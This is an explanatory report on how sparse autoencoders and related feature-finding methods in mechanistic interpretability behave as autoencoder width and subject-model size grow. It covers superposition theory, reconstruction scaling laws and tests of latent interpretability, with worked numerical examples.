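# How sparse autoencoders and other feature-finding methods scale with model size

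## What is a feature, and how does a sparse autoencoder look for one?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to break that activity into parts a person can understand, called features. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders as the most popular way to take a network apart without labelled examples. The first demonstrations used very small language models. Whether the method works better or worse on large ones depends largely on what "large" and "better" mean.

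### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both parts read from this running list, called the residual stream, and add their results back to it. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at a chosen point in the network, either in the residual stream or inside an MLP. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the residual stream holds 512 numbers per token, so each activation there is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

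A neuron is a single unit inside the MLP. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that this function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to line up meaningful properties with single neurons. The structure of the residual stream doesn't favor such alignment. One could rotate its whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would behave the same with entirely different coordinates.

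Much early interpretability work treated neurons as the natural parts to study, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer learns very little from seeing such a neuron fire. More importantly, reverse engineering a network depends on having parts that make sense one at a time, because nobody can inspect every combination of values that hundreds of neurons might take.

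The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others, and this interference stays low only if few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a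 pentagon.

The toy result shows that superposition can happen, and Elhage and colleagues themselves call it very unclear how far it carries over to real networks. Nor does a polysemantic neuron prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose that exactly one of four properties is present at any time, and that each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first property alone, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two of the properties, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the muddled neuron, though nothing overlaps. (A dispute in 2026 over how clear single neurons are in large models has reopened the question of how much superposition explains.)

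The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, a property that humans understand, would exclude any unnamed chemistry that a protein-folding model may rely on. They prefer the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. It also builds an assumption about network size into the definition. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found satisfying formal definitions elusive. This report uses the word more loosely, to mean a property of the input that the network under study (the subject model) is thought to represent, often as a direction in its activations. The feature's strength is then the distance along that direction, and features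 that are present together add up.

### How the autoencoder works

If there are more features than dimensions, older tools such as principal component analysis cannot find them all, because they return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder has no such limit. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x of d numbers into a much longer list z of n numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from z. Each entry of z is a latent. The term is deliberately neutral: a latent is a unit of the tool, and it may or may not match a feature of the subject model. The number of latents n is the autoencoder's width. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the two steps are, in slightly simplified notation:

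z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E is the encoder's weight matrix, D is the decoder's, and a and b are lists of constants (biases). Each column of D is one direction in activation space, and the columns together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values times a constant λ, and it pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, written L0, but a plain count gives no useful gradient for training, so they penalize the sum instead.

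For example, a sparse autoencoder for two-dimensional activations could have four latents whose directions are right (1, 0), up (0, 1), left (−1, 0) and down (0, −1), the same opposed pairs that the toy network formed. Suppose the encoder uses these same directions and both biases are zero. For the activation (3, 1), the encoder computes 3, 1, −3 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 3, 1, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), which reproduces the activation exactly with two active latents.

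If we now add a penalty with λ = 2, the perfect copy has a total loss of 0 + 2 × 4 = 8. If training lowers the encoder bias a to −1, the latents become 2, 0, 0, 0 and the copy becomes (2, 0). The squared error is then 1 + 1 = 2 and the penalty is 4, for a total of 6. The penalty has switched off the second latent, as intended, but it has also shrunk the first from 3 to 2, which makes the copy less accurate without making the latents sparser.

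The TopK autoencoder, which Gao and colleagues took over from earlier work by Makhzani and Frey, avoids this shrinkage. It drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents:

z = TopK(E(x − b)), with loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

With k = 1, the latent activations in the example are 3, 0, 0, 0 and the copy is (3, 0). Its squared error is 1, half that of the penalized version, which also has one active latent. With k = 2, the copy is perfect. TopK also lets the researcher set the sparsity level directly, which makes it much easier to compare autoencoders of different widths. Its drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, however complicated it is. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two later variants that loosen this restriction. BatchTopK shares a budget of active latents across a batch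 of tokens, and JumpReLU learns an activation threshold. The survey also covers transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding one activation.

All these designs can waste capacity on dead latents, which stop activating during training and never start again. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no steps to prevent it. An autoencoder can therefore have far fewer working latents than its nominal width suggests.

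### The first results, in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, two groups showed that the method finds readable units in language models. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP, about the simplest model that still had an MLP. They trained autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activations, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents, of which 168 were dead.

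One of those latents responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds as specifically to Arabic script, and the most similar one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. An autoencoder trained on a second model, which differed only in its random starting point, produced a closely matching latent, with a correlation of 0.91.

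Bricken and colleagues had picked that example because it was easy to check. To judge the typical latent, one of them rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which. A rating of 0 meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis, and ratings above 8 meant, roughly, "quite interpretable". The median was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents. The sample was small and the only rater was a member of the team, but the gap is wide, and ratings by a language model also favored latents.

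In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their latents scored higher on an automated test of interpretability than random directions, single coordinates, and directions found by principal and independent component analysis. This advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 the latents did about as well as independent component analysis, and in the last layer they barely improved on the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder or the test caused this, because the test ignored features' effects on the output, which may be the easier way to describe features in late layers.

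### Two kinds of growth

Claims that sparse autoencoders "scale" can refer to either a wider autoencoder on the same subject model or a larger subject model.

In the example above, widening means adding a fifth latent. Suppose it points along (3, 1), which as a direction of length one is about (0.95, 0.32). Its score on the activation is about 3.16, higher than any other latent's, so TopK with k = 1 selects it and rebuilds the activation perfectly, where the error was previously 1. The autoencoder has improved by the usual measure, reconstruction error. But if the subject model had really combined a "right" feature with an "up" feature, the new latent represents their combination rather than either feature. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token would reconstruct everything and explain nothing, because it would have a latent for every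 possible activation. The fitted laws for how error falls with width should therefore be read alongside other measures.

Larger subject models have longer activations (512 numbers in Pythia-70M, 1,024 in Pythia-410M) and presumably represent more things. Any comparison across subject models also has to hold something fixed, and the choice can change the result. An experimenter might fix the number of latents, the ratio of latents to activation length, or the autoencoder's share of the computing budget. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had eight times as many latents as the one-layer model had neurons, but it would have only half as many latents as dimensions on an activation of 8,192 numbers. A method could therefore look worse on larger models when the number of latents is fixed, yet steady when the autoencoder's share of the computing budget is fixed.

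### Four standards of success

Reconstruction is the easiest standard to measure. Normalized error divides the mean squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average. Squared error treats all parts of an activation alike, but a small part may determine the model's next word. Researchers therefore also measure downstream loss by replacing the real activation with the reconstruction, running the rest of the subject model, and checking how much worse it predicts text. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, perplexity, which increases as next-token predictions get worse, rose from 25 to 40.

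How large the damage from an autoencoder's reconstruction seems depends on what it is compared with. Bricken and colleagues compared it with the damage from setting the MLP's activations to zero, and found that their 4,096-latent autoencoder recovered 79% of what the layer contributes. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, which scored 98.2% on the corresponding test. They distrust that figure because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred a comparison based on training compute. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 performed as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The 79% and the 98.2% come from different points in the network, so they don't show whether the larger autoencoder did better.

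The method's appeal comes from clarity, meaning that a single latent should respond to one describable thing. Human ratings are the most trusted test of this but are far too slow for millions of latents, so most studies use automated explanation scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran each latent over 50,000 short fragments of web text, then showed GPT-4 five of the fragments that activated it most and asked for an explanation. GPT-3.5 used that explanation to predict the latent's activity on ten other fragments, half of them strongly activating and half random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A latent described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its explanation did not help predict its activity.

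These scores tend to be too high for broad explanations, and the problem gets worse in wider autoencoders because their latents are more specific. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scores well because it covers every case where the latent fires, and the score drops little for the many cases where "stop" appears and the latent doesn't fire. Scores can also be too high if the text fragments include only a neuron's strongest activations, since many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to just one thing in those fragments. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled fragments from the whole range of activity.

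Coverage measures how much of what the subject model represents has its own latent. It is the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody has a list of the true features to check against. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks on properties such as sentiment and language, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each answer. This test is easy to run, but it covers only features that a researcher thought of in advance. Artificial data allow an exact count because the true features are known, and the result depends heavily on the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment with 128 features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 and 23.4% at k = 50.

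A dictionary can have interpretable latents and still leave part of the activation unexplained. Cunningham and colleagues found that latents in small dictionaries, even ones with fewer latents than the activation has dimensions, were about as interpretable as those in large ones, but the small dictionaries accounted for less of the activation.

The last standard is usefulness, which means success at a task outside the autoencoder's own training, such as detecting a property of the text or changing the model's behaviour in a chosen way. Results on such a task mean little unless they are compared with another method's. Cunningham and colleagues gave Pythia-410M sentences like "Alice gave a snack to", changed which name should come next, and counted how many latents they had to edit to shift the model's prediction to the new name. They needed to edit fewer latents than principal components.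 For detection, Lamsiyah and colleagues hold that the fair comparison is with a simple classifier trained on the raw activations with the same information, which is harder to beat.

Even clear success on a task doesn't show that the latent corresponds to anything the subject model ordinarily uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat this as a separate question of mechanistic faithfulness. They describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a previously dormant pathway.

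## Why might larger models be easier or harder to decompose?

A larger subject model probably gives a sparse autoencoder more concepts to find, but its activation vectors also have more dimensions, which leaves more room between those concepts. Elhage and colleagues listed the net effect as an open question in 2022, noting that with enough scale, superposition might disappear, stay at a constant fraction of the features, or increase. Theory hasn't settled the question, but it suggests that the answer depends more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist.

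### More concepts, many of them rare

Language models know about obscure things. Elhage and colleagues report, for example, that models knew of several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A larger model can store more such facts. If each fact has its own direction, a dictionary wide enough for a small model will miss more of a large model's features.

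Rare features also take a lot of data to learn. A feature that appears once in 10 million tokens would appear only about 800 times in the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used. Even a latent that detected it perfectly would have a 37% chance of not activating for 10 million tokens, in which case it would count as dead.

If this argument is right, reconstruction at a fixed width and sparsity level should get worse as the subject model grows, and the rarest concepts should go missing first. A more capable model may also use more concepts on each token, such as the topic, the tone and the writer's likely aim. In that case, k has to grow as well as n.

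### More room between directions

The opposite argument comes from geometry. The cosine between two random directions in d-dimensional space is a sum of d small products, each as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is 1/√d. Activations in the smallest GPT-2 model have 768 dimensions, which gives a typical size of 0.036. Those in the largest GPT-3 model have 12,288, which gives 0.009.

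The overlaps add up when many features are active. Suppose 100 features are active at strength 1, and we measure the activation along another feature's direction. The 100 overlaps partly cancel, so their sum is typically 10 (√100) times a single overlap. This gives interference of 0.36 in the smaller space and 0.09 in the larger one. The larger space could hold 1,600 active features before the interference reached 0.36. By this argument, larger models should be easier to decompose as long as the number of active features grows more slowly than the number of dimensions.

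However, learned directions need not behave like random ones. Training can put two features in opposite directions (a cosine of −1) because ReLU removes the negative signal that each produces in the other. Elhage and colleagues also saw toy networks learn perpendicular directions for features that tend to occur together, where interference would be most harmful.

A large overlap doesn't always matter, either. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the example of a "happy" feature along (1, 0) and a "cat" feature along (0.5, 0.87), which have a cosine of 0.5. We can still measure "cat" without interference from "happy" by using the direction (0, 1.15), which is perpendicular to "happy". Interference depends on the overlap between the direction that stores one feature and the direction that reads another. The 1/√d figure is therefore a useful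 baseline, but we can't use it to determine how crowded a particular model is.

### When superposition appears

The toy network that arranged five features as a pentagon works as follows. Its input x is a list of feature strengths, each of which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

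h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The loss is the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is. A case with two equally important features and one dimension shows why rarity matters. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and the biases are zero. If the network uses the whole dimension for the first feature, it can't represent the second, and the average loss is p/3. If it stores them in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are present, and the average loss is p²/3. With p = 0.1, sharing the dimension reduces the loss from 0.033 to 0.003.

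The result also depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, then by the same calculation sharing is better only when p is below about 0.18. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found sharp boundaries of this kind between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension.

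Their most relevant experiment for scale used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Because there were far more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network stored, so a wider network was just as crowded as a narrow one. Crowding might even increase in real models if the additional features are rarer than those already stored, because rarer features take up less room. Superposition would fade only if the model began to run out of features worth storing.

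Elhage and colleagues also suggest that superposition may depend on architecture as well as size. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a few blocks of neurons run on each token, so extra neurons add less computation and there is less need for features to share them. Such a model should have less superposition than an ordinary one.

### How many active features can an activation carry?

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies when one can recover a long list of numbers from a shorter one. Recovery is possible if the long list is sparse enough. For a list of n features of which at most k are active, the activation needs a length of at least

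d ≥ C · k · log(n/k)

where C is a constant that depends on the setting. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, work through a case with a million features and 100 active at once. With C set to 1, this takes about 920 dimensions.

The number of dimensions required is much more sensitive to k, the number of active features, than to n, the total number of features. Increasing n a thousandfold, from a million to a billion, raises the requirement from 920 to about 1,610 dimensions. Doubling k from 100 to 200, with n still at a million, raises it to about 1,700.

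This condition assumes a decoder that can solve an optimization problem for every activation. The next layer of a network can't do this, because each of its neurons starts from a weighted sum. Garg and colleagues proved that reading every feature accurately with weighted sums takes at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(n/k) dimensions. The k is squared because they require accuracy for every possible combination of active features, including those whose overlaps all have the same sign. When the signs match, the 100 overlaps of 0.009 add up to 0.9 instead of 0.09. In the example with a million features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the requirement at about 20,000 dimensions. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is ample for a decoder that solves an optimization problem but far too few for weighted sums.

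The table applies these formulas to the two lengths used above, with all constants set to 1.

| | d = 768 | d = 12,288 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine between random directions | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Typical interference from 100 active features | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Active features recoverable out of a million, any decoder | about 80 | about 1,970 |
| Active features recoverable out of a million, weighted sums only | about 13 | about 74 |

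The last two rows are rough because the true constants are unknown, but the columns can still be compared. Sixteen times as many dimensions allow about 24 times as many active features with an unrestricted decoder, but fewer than six times as many with weighted sums. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to the weighted sum doesn't help much. Each latent in a ReLU autoencoder has exactly this form, so these autoencoders probably gain less from higher-dimensional activations than the standard compressed-sensing result suggests.

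Elhage and colleagues point out that if every feature is active on a fixed share of tokens, k grows in proportion to n, so the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to d. Larger models gain the full benefit of their extra dimensions only if their additional features are rare enough that k hardly changes.

### Recoverable features may still go unfound

These conditions assume that the decoder already has the right dictionary, but a sparse autoencoder has to learn one from the activations, and training may not find it. The encoder must also identify the active latents in a single step. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that a one-layer encoder cannot recover every sparse combination when there are more features than dimensions. This is a worst-case result, so an encoder may still recover most of the combinations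 it is given. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) also reports that simple sparse autoencoders fall short of the best possible recovery, and raises the question of which methods could handle tens of millions of features.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues investigated which part of the autoencoder causes it to fail. They created artificial activations from known features and tested recovery on feature combinations that were absent from the training data. They then replaced the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that computes the active features separately for each input. FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale they tried when it was given the true dictionary. It fell short when it used a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. An older dictionary learning method found better directions on small problems,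 but both methods failed with large numbers of features.

This is discouraging for larger subject models. Longer activation vectors help a decoder that has the right dictionary, but that dictionary is harder to learn when the model has more features. The diagnosis rests on artificial data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, but nobody has a true dictionary for those models to compare with.

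### Interference and model width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the toy network to develop a theory of why larger language models predict text better. They gave its features unequal frequencies, like those of words in a language, and adjusted the training procedure to control the degree of superposition. They also varied the number of dimensions, m.

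With weak superposition, the network stored the most common features without overlap and left out the rest. Its loss came from the missing features, so how fast the loss fell with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from the overlaps between them. A typical squared overlap is about 1/m, where m is the width, and the loss fell in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequency distributions. It fell faster only when a few features were much more common than the others.

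Under strong superposition, about m²/2 of the network's features, mostly the common ones, had small and fairly even overlaps, where m is the length of the activation. The other features overlapped more. If real models behave the same way, an activation of length 768 has room for roughly 295,000 well-separated features, and one of length 12,288 has room for about 75 million. This is one of the better theoretical reasons to expect larger models to be easier to decompose, since the number of features would have to grow as fast as the square of the activation length to cancel the benefit.

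To test the theory on real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for every next token. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m across four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. They inferred a power of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on Chinchilla, another family of language models.

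The match is good, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the measurement can't show that training arranged the directions in any special way. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m for a different reason. Tokens are only a stand-in for features, and sparse autoencoders mostly target abstract concepts in the middle layers, which might behave differently. Liu and colleagues also note that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly in depth. Added layers don't lengthen the activations, so the largest models may get less of this benefit than their parameter counts suggest.

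### Olah's conjecture

In the arguments so far, a feature is equally clear in any model that represents it. Chris Olah, who later co-wrote the toy-model paper, questioned this in conversations that Hubinger (2019) wrote up in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Hubinger stressed that the account was his own interpretation, but Olah commented on the post that it was "a pretty accurate description".

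Olah expected interpretability to fall, rise and then fall again as models get stronger. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the necessary concepts and so use muddled approximations. With more capacity, the concepts become crisp. His evidence for this was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Beyond roughly human-level performance, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien, so that they take more and more effort to understand but are very useful to anyone who masters them.

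Two image classifiers are weak evidence for a general curve. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, wasn't convinced that researchers understood the apparently humanlike concepts in such classifiers well enough to rely on them. He also observed that clear concepts can be hard to recover, since neuroscientists struggle to read people's concepts from the wiring of the brain even when other people understand those concepts easily. A larger model could have clearer concepts and still be harder for a sparse autoencoder to decompose.

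A fair test of the rise in clarity would compare features from models of several sizes trained on the same data, with coverage held fixed. If coverage varied, a method could seem to improve just by finding only the easy features. Olah's explanation also implies that where a small model merges two concepts and makes mistakes as a result, a larger one should separate them and stop making those mistakes. The claim that single neurons respond to narrower things in larger models would also support the conjecture, if it holds up. Flat or falling clarity in models well below human level would count against the conjecture, provided the models were already past the simplest stage.

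The final fall in interpretability is harder to test, because a latent with no good explanation may reflect either an alien concept or a badly trained autoencoder. Better evidence would be a latent that people can't describe even though it reappears in independently trained models and editing it changes their output predictably. Hubinger suspected that the fall reflects the limits of human readers, and that people working with AI assistance might avoid it. If so, stronger explainers should be able to describe latents that weaker ones can't.

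## What does a larger autoencoder gain on the same model?

If the subject model stays the same, a wider autoencoder reliably reconstructs the model's activations more accurately. The improvement slows quickly, and the best-fitting formulas include some error that extra width never removes. Scores on tests of the latents also tend to improve with width, but it is harder to tell how much of that improvement is real.

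### Early results from Anthropic

Scaling laws, which researchers developed for language models, are formulas fitted to small training runs that predict the results of larger ones. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied the idea to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer. They had no agreed measure of a good dictionary, so they used the training loss, which was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so the same amount of compute can train a wide autoencoder for fewer steps or a narrow one for more. Lindsey and colleagues varied both to find the lowest loss for each amount of compute, so that small experiments could guide the settings of large ones.

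In another note in the same collection, Anthropic's researchers report that loss fell consistently as they widened their autoencoders to several million latents. This held for several sizes of transformer, and for both MLPs and the residual stream, but it depended on an improved training recipe. With Bricken and colleagues' 2023 recipe, wide autoencoders often had a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical ones.

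Autoencoders with similar losses can differ greatly in sparsity. In one case, halving the number of latents and training for twice as long changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but reduced the number of active latents by 30%. Sparsity also has a large effect on the error. On the four-layer transformer's residual stream, an autoencoder with 131,072 latents had a normalized error of 0.10 with 82 active latents per token, 0.16 with 33, and 0.25 with 9.

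Anthropic asked readers to treat these notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. According to the note on scaling laws, the link between the loss and the usefulness of the latents is imperfect and may break down at a large enough scale.

### Error and compute

Gao and colleagues trained a series of TopK autoencoders, which fix the number of active latents k, on GPT-4 activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. For each compute budget, they recorded the lowest normalized error they could reach, whether or not the error was still falling. Apart from the smallest autoencoders, which were off the trend, the results followed this law:

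L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

Here C is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. More compute doesn't reduce the 0.09, and it reduces the rest slowly. At C = 10⁻⁷, the error is 0.09 + 0.22 = 0.31. With a hundred times as much compute (C = 10⁻⁵), it is 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24. Halving the reducible part takes 2^(1/0.084) times the compute, or about 3,800 times. Starting from C = 10⁻⁵, this would use about 4% of GPT-4's pretraining compute and lower the total error only to 0.16.

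Gao and colleagues call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. People usually want only predictions from a language model, so it makes sense to look for the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. But they want an autoencoder for its latents, and a wider autoencoder with lower error doesn't necessarily have better latents.

### Error, width and sparsity

Gao and colleagues therefore also trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving. Wider autoencoders need more tokens to reach that point. But Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that replaying stored activations works about as well as collecting fresh ones, once the stored activations are diverse enough.

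For the fully trained autoencoders on GPT-4, the error depended on both the number of latents n and the sparsity level k:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For any fixed k, this is a constant times a power of n, plus a floor. At k = 32 it becomes

L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 · n^(−0.163) + 0.199

With 131,072 latents, the reducible part is 0.220 and the total error is 0.419. With 128 times as many latents (16.8 million), the reducible part falls to 0.100 and the total to 0.299. At that size, the floor of 0.199 makes up two-thirds of the total error, so even an unlimited number of latents would remove only the other third.

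The table gives the same calculation for other sparsity levels.

| k | Power of n | Error with 131,072 latents | Error with 16.8 million latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.163 | 0.419 | 0.299 | 0.199 |
| 64 | −0.192 | 0.374 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| 128 | −0.221 | 0.336 | 0.231 | 0.177 |
| 256 | −0.250 | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.167 |

The reducible part of the error falls faster with width when k is larger. Raising k also lowers the error much more effectively than adding width. With 131,072 latents, raising k from 32 to 256 active latents brings the error down to 0.302, about what a 128-fold increase in width achieves at k = 32. But a person then has to read eight times as many latents for each token. The law stops holding as k approaches the activation's dimension, because reconstruction becomes trivial.

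The figures for 16.8 million latents are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues did train an autoencoder of about that size, but they didn't have enough compute to train it to convergence and left it out of this series. The floors are also extrapolations, and they differ between the two laws. At the plotted sparsity levels, from 32 to 512, the joint law gives a floor between 0.157 and 0.199, well above the 0.09 in the compute law. Both laws fit the data substantially better with a floor than without one, which is good evidence that the improvement slows down, but the height of the floor is much less certain.

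The numbers also depend on the setup. At 128 active latents, the error fell faster with width for TopK autoencoders than for ReLU ones. The error fell more slowly with width when the subject model was larger. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens. They found that tokens later in a passage were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because they carry more features, so the error on long documents is probably higher.

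### Why lower error doesn't guarantee better latents

An autoencoder describes an activation partly by which latents are active. Choosing 32 active latents out of 131,072 can convey up to 426 bits of information, and choosing 32 out of 16.8 million can convey up to 650, not counting how strongly each latent is active. A wider autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations more accurately even if people can't interpret its additional latents, as in the extreme case of an autoencoder with one latent for every possible activation.

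The extra accuracy captures information that the subject model uses. When Gao and colleagues varied the autoencoder's width on GPT-2 small and kept k fixed, the downstream loss fell along with the reconstruction error in a clean power law. This relationship did not hold when they changed k after training, so a lower error doesn't always mean a lower downstream loss.

The downstream test measures the reconstruction as a whole, so it can't show whether individual latents are any good. A wider autoencoder has some latents that represent properties a narrower one missed and others that divide a property the narrower one had already found into finer parts, and both kinds lower the error.

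### Tests of the latents on GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues tested the latents in four other ways, using GPT-2 small autoencoders with different values of n and k.

They first measured coverage by finding the latent that best predicted the answers in each of 61 classification tasks. Autoencoders with more latents generally did better. Increasing k, the number of latents active at once, helped up to a point, but results were worse at k = 512. The best latents also predicted the answers substantially better than the best single coordinates of the residual stream. On GPT-4, results improved as the autoencoder trained, even though it never saw the tasks' labels. In the 16-million-latent autoencoder, useful latents started to appear after about 10 billion of its 40 billion training tokens.

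Gao and colleagues describe this test as quite noisy. It may also favor wide autoencoders, because the score comes from the best latent and a wider autoencoder has more latents that could do well by chance. A different probing experiment, by the interpretability company Goodfire, showed no benefit from width. Goodfire varied the number of latents 16-fold and the amount of training data 8-fold, and every autoencoder scored between 0.775 and 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Goodfire cautions that this result covers only one location in one model. Still, it suggests that coverage can stop improving well before reconstruction error stops falling.

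To test clarity, Gao and colleagues used Neuron to Graph, a method that describes a latent with short token patterns. It takes a passage that activates the latent and removes earlier tokens until it reaches the shortest ending that still activates it. It then replaces each remaining token with padding, and if the token turns out not to matter, the pattern gets a wildcard in that position. Gao and colleagues built these patterns from up to 16 activations of each latent and used another 16 to check how many the patterns caught. To guard against the overly broad explanations that inflate other scores, they also measured how often the latent was active where the patterns predicted it would be.

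Latents were easiest to describe in autoencoders with many latents and few active at once. The exception was an autoencoder with only 2,048 latents, 512 of them active on each token. Its latents scored well because many were active so often that almost any pattern would match them.

Wider autoencoders do score better on this test, but this may simply be because their latents are more specific, and a latent that responds only to a particular phrase is easy to describe with a token pattern. The test misses latents that are clear but abstract. Gao and colleagues also tried explanations in ordinary English on 400 random latents per autoencoder, and found it hard to see any trend with n or k. They concluded that many of their latents, especially in GPT-4, didn't yet respond to a single thing consistently enough.

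They then tested clarity and reconstruction together on GPT-2 small. They predicted each latent's activity using only the token patterns that explain it, decoded those predictions into an activation, and ran the rest of the model from there. Wider and sparser autoencoders did better. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a simple model that uses only the previous token. However, the patterns left most of the autoencoder's original reconstruction unexplained.

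In their final test, they removed one active latent at a time and recorded how the scores for every possible token changed, at that position and later ones. If the model's computation consists of separable parts, removing one latent should change only a few scores. To count how many changed, they squared the sum of the absolute changes and divided by the sum of the squared changes. For example, if removing a latent changes 10 out of 100 scores by one unit each, this gives 10² / 10 = 10, or 10% of the scores.

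The result was 10–14% for the latents, compared with 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream. The effects generally became more concentrated as the number of latents or k increased, though the trend with k reversed at k = 512.

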